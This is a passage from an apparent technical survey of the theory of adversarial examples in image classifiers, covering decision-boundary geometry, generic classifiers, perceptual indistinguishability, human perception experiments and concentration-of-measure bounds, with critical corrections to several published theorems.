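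### The size of the boundary

A boundary can have zero volume and still have a large area, like a sheet of paper crumpled into a small box. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate this area by measuring the volume of the boundary's ε-neighbourhood. They use a formula Weyl published in 1939, which implies that this volume is approximately 2ε times the boundary's area when the boundary is smooth and ε is small enough.

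They drew 100,000 random points from a chosen part of the input space and ran a fast one-step attack from each. The share of points at which the attack changed the label within distance ε estimates the neighbourhood's volume. The estimate tends to be too low because the attack can miss a nearby boundary. They sampled around training images and around boundary points between training images of different classes, using networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

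Burfitt and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several rates of dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step. For convolutional networks, the boundary around the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The boundary between classes generally grew with dropout. Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, showed no such pattern.

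These measurements do not show whether mistakes are ε-dense at the distances that attackers use. The values of ε were between 0.0003 and 0.003 in l-infinity distance, less than a tenth of the usual limit of 8/255. The area of a boundary also does not determine how far most points are from it. The hundred or so strips in the earlier example could be packed into the first fiftieth of the line, with gaps as wide as the strips. The boundary would be about the same size, but more than 97% of points would be over 0.005 from any mistake.

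### Holes in decision regions

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested a different global property, whether decision regions are simply connected. A connected region is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A disc is simply connected, but a ring is not. Equivalently, a surface inside the region can fill any loop.

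They took four images to which a network gave the same label and joined them in a loop of images that all had that label. They then tried to fill the loop with a mesh of four-sided patches. They accepted a patch if every point on a test grid had the right label, or if its four corners had the right label and were within about half a brightness level of one another, averaged over the image. They divided each patch that failed into four and nudged any wrongly labelled new corners back into the region with the right label.

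The procedure filled all 6,000 loops that Swaminathan and Akgün tried on ImageNet networks, 1,000 for each of six networks. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, it filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for networks with random weights. This comparison needs care because an untrained network gave the same label to all 10,000 test images, so they had to adjust the random networks' scores to obtain more than one region. The 643 failures do not prove that holes exist, because the procedure stops after a fixed number of subdivisions.

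As a control, they ran the procedure on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a brightness level, but it missed holes of half that size or less. The mesh can also miss small patches with another label. When they checked two of the ImageNet surfaces more finely, six of 8,450 points had the wrong label.

Even a perfect version of this test could not detect the pockets conjectured in 2013. If a small disc is removed from a region of the plane, a loop around the hole can't be shrunk to a point within the region. In three or more dimensions, a loop can slip around a missing ball and then shrink. A decision region in 150,528 dimensions could therefore contain any finite number of separate ball-shaped pockets of other labels and still be simply connected.

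## Is a typical classifier vulnerable?

In one natural sense of "typical", a typical classifier is vulnerable at every input and at every distance, but no neural network is typical in that sense. Whether vulnerability is generic depends on which classifiers we consider and on when two of them count as close.

### Classifiers without continuous scores

Suppose there are two labels, and a classifier can be any measurable set A, meaning any set of inputs that has a well-defined probability. The classifier gives the first label to inputs in A and the second label to all others. Let μ be a distribution of inputs on the cube that gives no single image positive probability but gives every ball positive probability. The uniform distribution is an example. The distance between two classifiers is the probability that they disagree:

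d(A, B) = μ(inputs that lie in exactly one of A and B).

Classifiers that disagree only on a null set count as the same. This space is complete, so Baire's theorem applies to it.

For a comeagre set of these classifiers, both labels have positive probability in every ball. To prove this, we need only consider the countably many balls with rational centres and radii, because every ball contains one of them. Fix one such ball, and let G be the set of classifiers that give each label with positive probability inside it.

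- G is open. If the rarer label has probability t inside the ball, a classifier at distance less than t from the original cannot have lost either label there.
- G is dense. Suppose a classifier gives one label almost everywhere in the ball. The ball contains smaller balls whose probability is positive but as low as we like. Swapping the label on one of them gives a member of G arbitrarily close to the original classifier.

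Each rational ball gives one open dense set, and the classifiers that lie in all of these sets form a comeagre set.

With such a classifier, there are inputs with the other label arbitrarily close to every input, so every input is vulnerable at every distance. This is still true if only mistakes count as adversarial examples. Two classifiers disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong, so replacing each classifier by its set of mistakes leaves the distances between classifiers unchanged. The mistakes of a generic classifier therefore also have positive probability in every ball.

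High accuracy doesn't prevent this vulnerability. The classifiers with an error rate below 1%, or below any smaller positive limit, form an open set, and generic classifiers are comeagre within it too. A generic classifier's mistakes can therefore be extremely rare and still dense, the combination Szegedy and colleagues conjectured.

Erdös and Oxtoby described how to construct such sets in 1955. The construction starts in the first ball on the list with one nowhere dense set of positive measure for each label, chosen so that none overlap. Nowhere dense sets leave holes in every ball, so the second ball has room for another such collection, and so on down the list. Each label then gets all the sets chosen for it, and one label also gets the remaining points. If the chosen sets are small enough, the resulting classifier differs from a constant one on less than 1% of inputs.

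Measure theory gives the same answer as topology in this space. Prevalence has a counterpart for sets, in which the random perturbation swaps labels on a random set instead of adding a random function. The same construction can supply disjoint sets of positive measure, with infinitely many inside each ball. A coin toss for each set decides whether to swap its labels. Whatever the original classifier, the new one gives a single label almost everywhere in a ball only if infinitely many coins land in one of two prescribed patterns, which has probability zero.

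A generic classifier is vulnerable everywhere, but random noise could still miss the adversarial examples. When inputs are uniformly distributed, Lebesgue's density theorem implies that for almost every input, the fraction of a surrounding ball that has the input's label tends to 1 as the ball shrinks. Sufficiently small random changes therefore almost never flip a typical input's label.

### Continuous scores

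This result also holds for a typical classifier that compares a score with a threshold, if the score can be any integrable function and the distance between two scores is their average absolute difference. A lemma in Tel Aviv University's *Typical functions like to embed* (2013) concerns functions on an interval, but its proof also works on a cube. It implies that, in every ball, a generic score falls in every open range of values with positive probability. Both labels therefore appear in every ball, wherever the threshold is.

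The result changes if the scores must be continuous and the distance between two score functions is their largest difference at any input. Let f be the first label's score minus the second's, so the decision boundary is the set where f = 0. For a generic f, the boundary has measure zero and is nowhere dense.

The proof again uses Baire's theorem. For any δ > 0, the functions whose boundary has probability less than δ form an open set. If f is in this set, the inputs where |f| ≤ η shrink to the boundary of f as η falls to zero, so they have probability less than δ for some η > 0. Any function within η of f can be zero only at those inputs, so it is in the set too. The set is also dense, because adding a constant to f makes the boundary null for all but countably many constants, as the earlier argument about biases showed. A generic function therefore belongs to these sets for every δ = 1,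 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which means its boundary is null. Since the boundary is also closed, it is nowhere dense.

The same conclusion holds in the sense of prevalence, and the random perturbation can be as simple as a constant drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With more than two labels, the argument applies to each pair of labels.

A stronger theorem from Tel Aviv University covers every threshold at once. It gives a set of inputs with full measure on which a generic continuous function f never takes the same value twice, so each boundary f = t contains at most one input from that set. The boundaries can still have high dimension. According to *Topological Hausdorff dimension and level sets of generic continuous functions on fractals* (2011), the highest dimension that the sets f = t reach for a generic continuous function is one less than a suitably defined dimension of the whole space. For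 an n-dimensional cube, that is n − 1, the same as for a flat surface that divides the cube.

Almost every input is therefore some positive distance from a generic boundary, but this distance can be tiny. At any fixed distance ε, neither vulnerability nor robustness is generic. Take ε = 0.005 and consider two functions:

- If f = 2 everywhere, every function within 1 of f is positive everywhere. The classifier gives all inputs the same label, and none of them is vulnerable to a change of label.
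- If f = 2cos(200πx₁), where x₁ is one colour value, then f is 2 at every multiple of 0.01 and −2 halfway between them. Every function within 1 of f has the same signs at those points, so both labels occur within 0.005 of every input.

Each example is surrounded by a ball of functions that behave the same way. Since a ball is neither meagre nor shy, neither behaviour is exceptional in the topological or measure-theoretic sense.

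The two spaces give different answers because they measure a small patch of mistakes differently. Changing the label on a tiny ball moves a classifier almost no distance if distance is the probability of disagreement. But if distance is the largest difference in scores, overturning a lead of m moves the classifier by at least m, however small the ball is.

### Where neural networks fit in

The first theorem does not apply to any neural network, whatever its architecture or weights. If one label scores strictly higher than all the others at some input, it also does so throughout a ball around that input, because the network's scores are continuous. If no label does so at any input, the tie-breaking rule gives every input the same label. In both cases the network gives only one label in some ball, which a generic measurable classifier never does.

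Networks are nevertheless dense among measurable classifiers, meaning that they come arbitrarily close to every one. Continuous scores can match any measurable classifier outside a set of small probability, and Grigsby and Lindsey cite the universal approximation theorem, by which large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact set. Networks still form a meagre set, just as the rational numbers are dense but meagre among the real numbers.

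For any fixed distance ε, finitely many balls of radius ε/2 cover the cube, and the classifiers that use both labels in each ball form an open dense set. So for any network there is another, perhaps larger, that disagrees with it on fewer than one input in a million and is vulnerable at distance ε on every input.

The second network need not be much larger. When inputs are uniform and ε = 0.005, adding 201 very thin strips at intervals of 0.005 in one colour value is enough, with scores that alternately force the first and second labels. This takes about 600 extra ReLU units, three per strip. Networks that are vulnerable everywhere therefore exist close to every accurate network, but the argument gives no reason to think that training would produce one.

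Even this consequence can fail when the layout is fixed. Petersen and colleagues show that for ReLU and several other common activation functions, the functions that a fixed layout can compute are not dense among continuous functions. The natural space is then the space of weights, which has finitely many dimensions and an ordinary volume. Similar weights give similar functions, but similar functions can require very different weights. They find a sequence of networks whose functions approach zero everywhere, while any weights that produce them must grow without limit.

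In papers on neural networks, "generic" usually describes a network whose weights lie outside a null set of exceptional cases. Each ReLU unit switches on or off at a flat surface in its layer's input space. Grigsby and Lindsey call a network generic if, in every layer, these surfaces are in general position. In two dimensions the surfaces are lines, and general position means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) uses a related condition that also holds for almost all weights, and neither condition involves robustness.

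Such conditions can restrict the topology of decision regions. Grigsby and Lindsey prove that, for almost all ReLU networks with a single hidden layer one unit wider than the input, each decision region has at most one bounded piece, except at exceptional thresholds. This means the errors can't form many separate bounded pockets, but the boundary could still pass close to every image. They point out that regions with the same topology can have very different shapes and volumes.

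A result that holds for all weights outside a null set also cannot settle whether networks are robust at a fixed distance, because robust and vulnerable networks can each occupy a positive volume in weight space. If the architecture is large enough, some weights produce a constant classifier whose top score leads by a clear margin, and others produce narrow strips of alternating classes. Small changes to either set of weights preserve the behaviour. Saying that most networks are vulnerable requires a probability distribution over weights, which is why Daniely and Mehalel's theorem is about networks with random weights.

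### The features people use

The choice of distance between images matters as much as the choice of distance between classifiers. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi compare two alternatives to pixel distance. They divide both a classifier and human labelling into a step that extracts features from an image and a simple rule that labels those features. Let d₁(x, x′) be the distance between images x and x′ in the classifier's features, and d₂(x, x′) the distance in the features that people use.

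They call a classifier strong-robust if two images within a distance δ₂ in human features almost always get the same label from the classifier, provided people also give them the same label. Their main theorem adds a continuity assumption about the classifier and concludes that it is strong-robust if and only if

d₂(x, x′) < δ₂ implies d₁(x, x′) < δ₁.

Images that are similar in the human features must also be similar in the classifier's features. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the classifier's topology must be finer than the human one.

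They conclude that a single unnecessary feature is enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits uses every feature that people use, plus the brightness of one background pixel. Changing that pixel leaves the features people use the same but moves the image in the classifier's feature space, possibly across the decision boundary. The classifier may still be perfectly accurate on ordinary images if the pixel's brightness is correlated with the digit.

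The theorem needs two corrections. Wang and colleagues assume that, with probability one, images within δ₁ of each other in the classifier's features get the same label. They call this continuity almost everywhere, but it is a much stronger condition. Ordinary continuity almost everywhere only requires the decision boundary to have measure zero, so many close pairs of images can still lie on opposite sides of it. The stronger assumption makes half of the theorem immediate, because images that are close in human features are also close in the classifier's features and therefore get the same label.

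The other half is false as stated, because an unnecessary feature does harm only if it can affect the label. A classifier that gives every image the same label is strong-robust, as Wang and colleagues note, and it remains so however many unnecessary features it extracts and ignores.

How much harm an unnecessary feature does depends on how strongly it influences the classifier. Suppose people label an input by the sign of x₁, and a classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 0.01x₂, with both features between −1 and 1. An attacker who can change only x₂ can flip the classifier's output only if x₁ lies between −0.01 and 0.01. If x₁ is uniform, that is 1% of inputs. Wang and colleagues let features take any real value, so in their setting an attacker could flip the output for every input by moving x₂ far enough from zero. Pixel values are bounded, so an image classifier's use of an unnecessary feature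 does not show that most inputs are vulnerable.

### Chains of indistinguishable inputs

Two pictures of a digit with different backgrounds may be identical in the features that decide the label, although anyone can tell the pictures apart. Kamberov's *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which two inputs are close only if a person in a given context cannot tell them apart. Kamberov calls such inputs Doppelgängers and points out that people can easily distinguish most published adversarial examples from the originals.

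Let N(x) be the set of inputs that a person cannot tell apart from x. Kamberov's perceptual topology is the smallest one in which every N(x) is open. It can be very different from the topology of pixel distance because indistinguishability is often not transitive. A person may be unable to tell x from y or y from z, yet easily tell x from z.

Under Weber's law, for example, people notice a difference in a stimulus such as weight only when it exceeds a fixed fraction of the stimulus. If that fraction is 2%, a person cannot tell 100 grams from 101, 101 from 102, or 102 from 103, but can tell 100 from 103. A chain of 36 unnoticeable steps leads from 100 grams to 200.

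If a classifier calls 100 grams "light" and 200 grams "heavy", the label must change somewhere along the chain between them, and the two weights on either side of that change are indistinguishable. The same is true of any classifier that uses both labels on this range. More generally, two inputs belong to the same group if a chain connects them. A classifier can use m labels without separating any indistinguishable pair if and only if there are at least m groups. *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* includes a variant of the Weber example with a break in the scale, where people can always tell stimuli on one side from those on the other. The only safe way to divide that scale into two labels is at the break.

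Suppose people cannot see a change of one brightness level in each colour value. A cross-fade then links any two 8-bit images by a chain of at most 255 such steps, so all these images belong to one group. Every classifier that uses at least two labels must therefore give different labels to two images that people cannot tell apart, and so must a person who has to label every picture in a cross-fade from a cat to a dog. Adding a third label for unclear pictures doesn't solve the problem, because the label must still change from "cat" to "unclear" at some step. Kamberov gives a similar warning about adding a separate label for unfamiliar data.

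The cube is connected, so any classifier that uses two labels has a boundary, and inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close together. The argument is a discrete version of this fact.

### Are most classifiers vulnerable to indistinguishable changes?

Kamberov concludes that "the vast majority of classifiers are vulnerable" to such changes, counting a classifier as vulnerable if it assigns different labels to even one indistinguishable pair. The share of inputs that are vulnerable is the probability of the region of conceptual ambiguity, Kamberov's term for the set of inputs that have an indistinguishable partner with a different label. It is an upper limit on the success rate of any attack that uses only indistinguishable changes.

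The chain argument proves that this region is not empty but gives no lower bound on its probability. Suppose weights are uniformly distributed between 1 and 100 grams, people notice differences of at least 2%, and a classifier changes its label at 50 grams. The region runs from about 49 to 51 grams and contains about 2% of inputs. Kamberov's definition counts this classifier as vulnerable, even though the other roughly 98% of inputs are safe.

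Another example in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* has inputs that follow a bell curve around zero, with variance 1/2. The true label changes at zero, and Weber's law applies separately to positive and negative inputs. A classifier that changes its label at a positive threshold instead misclassifies the inputs between zero and the threshold. With a noticeable difference of 2%, moving the threshold from 1.5 down to 0.71 raises accuracy from 52% to 66%, but also raises the share of vulnerable inputs from 0.35% to its maximum of 0.96%. Moving the threshold closer to zero then improves both, and at zero the classifier is perfect and has no vulnerable inputs. So adversarial training could increase vulnerability for a while as it improves accuracy, as Kamberov says, but this classifier is always safe on at least 99% of inputs.

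Kamberov's claim is correct as a count of all possible classifiers, and a much stronger one is true. If N images fall into p groups, there are 2ᴺ ways to assign two labels to the images, but only 2ᵖ of them never give different labels to two indistinguishable images. Suppose we label every possible 8-bit image of CIFAR-10 size by tossing a coin. An image with no values at either end of the scale has more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ neighbours within one brightness level, and it is vulnerable unless they all get the same label as it does. Almost every labelling is therefore vulnerable at every image, but is also right only about half the time.

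The theorem about measurable classifiers gives the corresponding result for a continuous range of inputs. If every N(x) contains a small ball in pixel distance, a generic measurable classifier has both labels in every N(x), even among classifiers with 99% accuracy. Neural networks are again exceptions, though the chain argument still shows that a vulnerable input exists for them. That input could be a blend of two photographs rather than an image anyone would photograph.

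Kamberov also relates vulnerability to accuracy, assuming that the true labelling always gives indistinguishable inputs the same label and that the probability of N(x) has a positive lower bound. K is the largest value, over all inputs x, of the probability of x's class divided by the probability of N(x). Recall is the share of a class that the classifier labels correctly.

- If recall is below 1/K for every class, every correctly labelled input is vulnerable. N(x) lies entirely within x's class, and the correctly labelled part of the class is too small to fill it.
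- If recall is above 1 − 1/K for every class, every misclassified input has an indistinguishable partner that the classifier labels correctly. In this case the wrongly labelled part is too small to fill N(x).

Kamberov infers that very inaccurate classifiers cannot gain robustness by giving up accuracy, and that very accurate ones can become more robust only by making fewer mistakes.

Neither result covers an ordinary image classifier. The cross-fade shows that the first assumption fails for the set of all images whenever there are two or more labels. The results could hold for a narrower set, such as clear photographs with gaps between the classes, but K would probably be very large. If the images indistinguishable from a given photograph make up a millionth of its class, neither result applies unless recall is below 0.0001% or above 99.9999%.

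### Changes that people do notice

People can be the classifier under attack. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the common assumption that small pixel changes do not affect the categories people see. They altered ImageNet photographs from nine animal categories using attacks on several versions of ResNet-50, some trained ordinarily and some adversarially. People then saw each altered image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine categories.

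Changes designed to fool the ordinary network had little effect on people, but those designed to fool an adversarially trained network had a large effect. At an l2 distance of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending the photograph with a real image from the intended category, up to the same distance, did not raise that share above its starting level.

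A distance of 30 is small compared with the typical 130 between two ImageNet images. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes of size 30 do not affect how people categorize images. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size for people, as it does for networks.

These images do not show that people have the weakness Kamberov describes. A change of 30, spread evenly, moves each colour value by about 20 brightness levels, which is easy to see. If most people call the altered picture a cat, the label "dog" is also doubtful. The experiment is stronger evidence that a picture's content can change within a limit on pixel distance, as it did in Tramèr and colleagues' goldfinch example at a distance of 19.

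Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that every image has such a change nearby. Their success rates depend on the networks that designed the changes, so better networks might find more of them, or smaller ones. The effect was much the same for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so the short viewing time does not seem to explain it. People were still more robust than the adversarially trained network, and disrupting their answers equally often typically took a change about twice as large. Even with the most efficient network tested, people chose the intended category more than 10% of the time only once the change reached a distance of about 9, or six brightness levels per colour value.

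## Does high dimension force adversarial examples on every classifier?

High dimension forces adversarial examples on every classifier only if the inputs are spread out widely enough. At a fixed distance, neither vulnerability nor robustness is generic among continuous scores, so a guarantee must come from something else, such as the distribution of inputs. The theorems in this section apply to any classifier and give an upper bound on the distance from a random input to the nearest adversarial example. Nearly all rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not too small.

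### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Suppose the n numbers in an input are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(t) be the probability that one such number is below t. If a set of inputs has probability Φ(a), then

Pr[ε-neighbourhood of the set] ≥ Φ(a + ε).

This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson, and separately Borell, proved in the 1970s. The classical isoperimetric inequality states that a ball has the smallest surface of all bodies with a given volume. It applies to neighbourhoods because thickening a body slightly adds volume in proportion to its surface.

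Of all sets with a given probability under the normal distribution, a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat surface, grows most slowly. The half-space where the first coordinate is below a has probability Φ(a). Its ε-neighbourhood is the half-space where the first coordinate is below a + ε, which has probability Φ(a + ε), so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds with equality.

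Suppose a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. Since Φ(−2.326) ≈ 0.01 and Φ(2.326) ≈ 0.99, the points within distance 2 × 2.326 ≈ 4.65 of an error have total probability at least 99%. This bound doesn't depend on the shape of the set of errors or on n.

The dimension n matters because a typical input's length grows with it. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the length is about √n. That is 55 at the size of a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) and 388 at the usual ImageNet size (n = 150,528). A change of 4.65 is 8.4% of the typical length at CIFAR-10 size and 1.2% at ImageNet size.

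Other arrangements of the errors are worse for the classifier. Suppose we put them all in a ball around the origin, to keep them as far as possible from where inputs usually fall. The length of a random input in 3,072 dimensions has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so a ball that contains 1% of the probability must have a radius of about 53.8, while 99% of inputs have a length below 57.1. A perturbation of length 3.3 is therefore enough to move 99% of inputs into the ball.

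Reducing the error rate increases the distance from inputs to the nearest error, but slowly. The table gives the distances within which the inequality guarantees that half of all inputs, and then 99%, have an error.

| Error rate | Reaches half of inputs | Reaches 99% | Share of typical length, n = 3,072 | Share of typical length, n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
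| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 | 12.8% | 1.8% |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 | 15.0% | 2.1% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.26 | 11.59 | 20.9% | 3.0% |

A classifier with an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ would almost certainly pass any random test that anyone could run, yet in the higher dimension almost every input could still be misclassified after a 3% change. If the error rate is exactly zero, the inequality doesn't guarantee that any input is close to an error.

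### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer and colleagues proved a version of this result for their two concentric spheres. On a sphere, the counterpart of a half-space is a cap, the piece that a flat cut removes. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman showed in 1977 that, among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap has the greatest average distance from a random point.

Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere therefore begins only 2.33/√n from the equator, or about 0.10 in 500 dimensions, so nearly all of the sphere is close to the equator. By the theorem, if a classifier has error rate δ on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most a constant times Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)/√n.

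Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three different architectures and compared each network's error rate with the average distance to its errors. The distances were close to the largest that the error rates allow, whether the network had one hidden layer or eight. The network described earlier fits this pattern. Its errors lie at an average distance of 0.18, and the limit would be 0.22 if its error rate were three in ten million, which is about the highest rate that its tests leave plausible.

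The theorem uses the error-region definition, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier, and training can produce such a classifier on this task. Gilmer and colleagues also tried a network that squares its hidden units, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid. The network classifies every point correctly if the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres, as it did after training on 50 million points. When the network was trained on only one million, the ellipsoid was wrong along 325 of its 500 axes, although the network still made no errors on 20 million random points.

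### Any concentrated space

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses only the concentration function α(b), so its argument does not need to identify the best shape for a set of errors. This function is the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least one half. In a concentrated space, α(b) is tiny even when b is small compared with typical distances.

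If a classifier's errors have probability greater than α(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. To see why, suppose the contrary. Then the set S of inputs farther than b from every error has probability at least one half, so the inputs farther than b from S have probability at most α(b). Since the errors have probability greater than α(b), at least one of them lies within b of S, which contradicts the definition of S.

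In the second and final step of the proof, the inputs within b of an error make up at least half of the space, so going a further distance b′ reaches everything except a set of probability α(b′). For the normal distribution, α(2.33) is 1%, and two steps of that size again total 4.65.

This version applies to many spaces, including the sphere, the cube and the set of all permutations of a list. It also applies to any input whose n coordinates are independent, whatever their distributions, if distance means the number of coordinates that change. The inputs within distance b of a set of probability p then have total probability at least 1 − exp(−b²/n)/p. For 3,072 independent colour values and an error rate of 1%, changing at most 169 values (5.5%) turns 99% of inputs into errors. For 150,528 values, it takes at most 1,178 changes (0.8%). *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows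 that an attacker can also find the errors for such inputs in polynomial time, provided they are not too rare.

The constants are tighter when the input consists of n random bits. Diochnos and colleagues found that, for large n, changing at most 1.17√n bits raises the adversarial risk from 1% to one half. For 3,072 bits, that is about 65.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also use the error-region definition, so their main theorem does not cover perfect classifiers. An appendix extends the method to label changes that need not be errors.

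Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumes a condition on each class separately. If any subset holds a share p of the class's probability, then all of the class's probability can be moved into that subset with a root-mean-square movement of at most σ√(2 ln(1/p)). Talagrand proved an inequality of this kind for the normal distribution. For a normal distribution with correlated coordinates, σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction.

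The proof compares two such subsets. One is the set of errors, with share p of the class, and the other is the set of safe inputs, with share q, which are all farther than ε from any error. Moving the errors' probability onto the safe inputs takes a distance of at least ε. But one way to do it is to spread the errors' probability back over the whole class and then gather it on the safe inputs. So

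ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/p)) + σ√(2 ln(1/q)).

If p is 1%, the safe share q must be below 1% once ε exceeds 6.07σ. The Gaussian inequality gives 4.65σ, so the more general bound is about 30% larger. The general result also covers distributions on curved surfaces, with distance measured along the surface, and any distribution produced from a suitable one by a map that stretches distances only to a limited extent. Although Dohmatob uses the corrupted-instance definition, the bound is infinite for a classifier that is perfect on the class, because ln(1/p) is infinite when p is zero.

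Dohmatob also derives a much smaller limit for l-infinity distance, of order σ/√n, but this corollary is wrong because its proof reverses an inclusion between neighbourhoods. If a classifier errs exactly on the inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33, an attacker must change that coordinate by the same amount in l-infinity distance as in l2 distance, and changing the other coordinates doesn't help.

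### Classifiers that make no mistakes

Even a classifier that never errs must switch from one label to another somewhere. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) bound the distance from an image to such a switch. They assume that images come from a generator, a function g that turns a list z of d independent standard normal numbers into an image. Many image-generating neural networks work this way, with d around 100. They also assume that g is smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

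Each label now corresponds to a region of the space of lists. If no label covers more than half of the probability, then for any given label, the other labels together cover at least half. The Gaussian inequality implies that most lists with the given label are close to a list with a different one, and smoothness carries this over to images. Adding up over all labels gives

Pr[a change of size at most η flips the label] ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

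For η = 2L this is 83%. If we scale the images so that their average length matches that of z, a typical image has length about √d, so a change of 2L is small whenever L is much less than √d.

More labels make the guarantee stronger. With two equally likely labels, half of all lists are within 0.67 of a list with a different label. With ten labels the distance falls to 0.36, and with a thousand to 0.20. The most robust classifiers have flat boundaries in the space of lists. A checkerboard of unit cubes is much less robust. With d = 100, a change of 0.05 can change the label of more than 99% of lists, compared with 4% for two labels separated by a flat boundary through the origin.

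This theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it applies to perfect classifiers as much as to bad ones.

Shafahi and colleagues cover perfect classifiers without a generator. They work in the cube directly and assume only that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number U. The uniform distribution has U = 1, and a class that occupies a small part of the cube has a larger U. Take any classifier and any class whose label covers at most half of the cube's volume. A random image from that class is then misclassified, or within l2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

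1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The proof turns the cube into a normal distribution. Applying Φ to each coordinate converts standard normal numbers into uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and it never stretches a distance by more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The other labels cover at least half of the cube, so the Gaussian inequality limits the volume of the safe region, where the classifier gives the class its own label and no change of size ε alters it, to 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε). This is less than exp(−πε²)/(2πε). A class with density at most U can put at most U times that volume of its probability there. (The published formula has exp(−2πε²), but the proof supports only the weaker exp(−πε²).)

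If images were uniform, a change of length 1 would be enough for 99.3% of them, in a cube whose diagonal is 55 or 388. The guarantee therefore depends on U, which can be extremely large. At an l2 distance of 1.7, the equivalent of the usual CIFAR-10 limit, the theorem guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 146,000. In 3,072 dimensions, a class spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 0.996 already has a density that high, so the theorem doesn't establish whether such a class is robust.

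The theorem is also weak for l-infinity distance, where it gives the same bound as for l2. This is not a flaw in the proof, because a classifier that depends only on whether one colour value is above 1/2 is safe on about 94% of uniformly random images against l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, in every dimension. An attacker with an l2 allowance of 1.7 can always defeat this classifier by making the whole change to that one value.

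### More pixels do not by themselves reduce robustness

In one example, every pixel of an image has the same shade of grey. One class contains dark images with values up to 0.4, and the other contains light images with values from 0.6. If a classifier compares the average brightness with 0.5, an attacker has to move any image by at least 0.1√n in l2 distance to change its label. This minimum is 5.5 at CIFAR-10 size and 39 at ImageNet size. It grows with the dimension and stays at 10% of the cube's diagonal. The theorem does not apply to these classes because they have zero volume and no finite U.

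Shafahi and colleagues make the same point with handwritten digits. They replace each pixel of an MNIST image with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the l2 norm of each image, and the l2 distance between any two images, by b. They prove that every classifier of the original images is vulnerable at distance ε with a given probability if and only if every classifier of the enlarged images is vulnerable at distance bε with the same probability. The size of the change relative to the image therefore stays the same. As b grows, U rises just fast enough to cancel the gain from the exponential. Shafahi and colleagues call the question whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

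Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, need the data to be spread out in only one part of the space. Instead of isoperimetry, their proof uses the fact that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface. Shrinking a ball's radius by 1% in 3,072 dimensions leaves a fraction 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of its volume. Suppose part of a class lies in a ball with no large peaks of density, and every point on the ball's surface is within distance Δ of a point with a different label. Then almost all of that part of the class is within a distance of Δ plus 1% of the ball's radius from a point with a different label. Much of this result comes from the second condition, which already assumes that other labels surround that part of the class.

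### Counting every image a computer can store

The most general theorem makes no assumption about where images come from. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) give equal weight to every image of a given size and bit depth. They call a class interesting if it contains at least one image but no more than half of all images. If every label is in use, at most one class is not interesting.

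The proof links two images if they differ in exactly one colour value, so the length of the shortest path between two images is the number of values that differ. Any set containing at most half of the images grows very quickly as we add its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. If a class is no larger than that and k is large enough, few of its images can be more than k steps from every other label. Otherwise, everything within k steps of those images would also belong to the class, and that would be more images than the class contains.

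For images made of N numbers and any c > 0, less than a fraction 2·exp(−2c²) of the images in an interesting class keep their label under every change to at most 2 + c√N values. Changing at most 92 of 3,072 values is therefore enough to change the label of more than 99% of the class, and at ImageNet size 633 of 150,528 values are enough. A separate bound for l2 distance, which depends on the bit depth, gives distances of 3.7 and 6.3 for 8-bit images of these two sizes. These results hold for every interesting class, even one with very few images.

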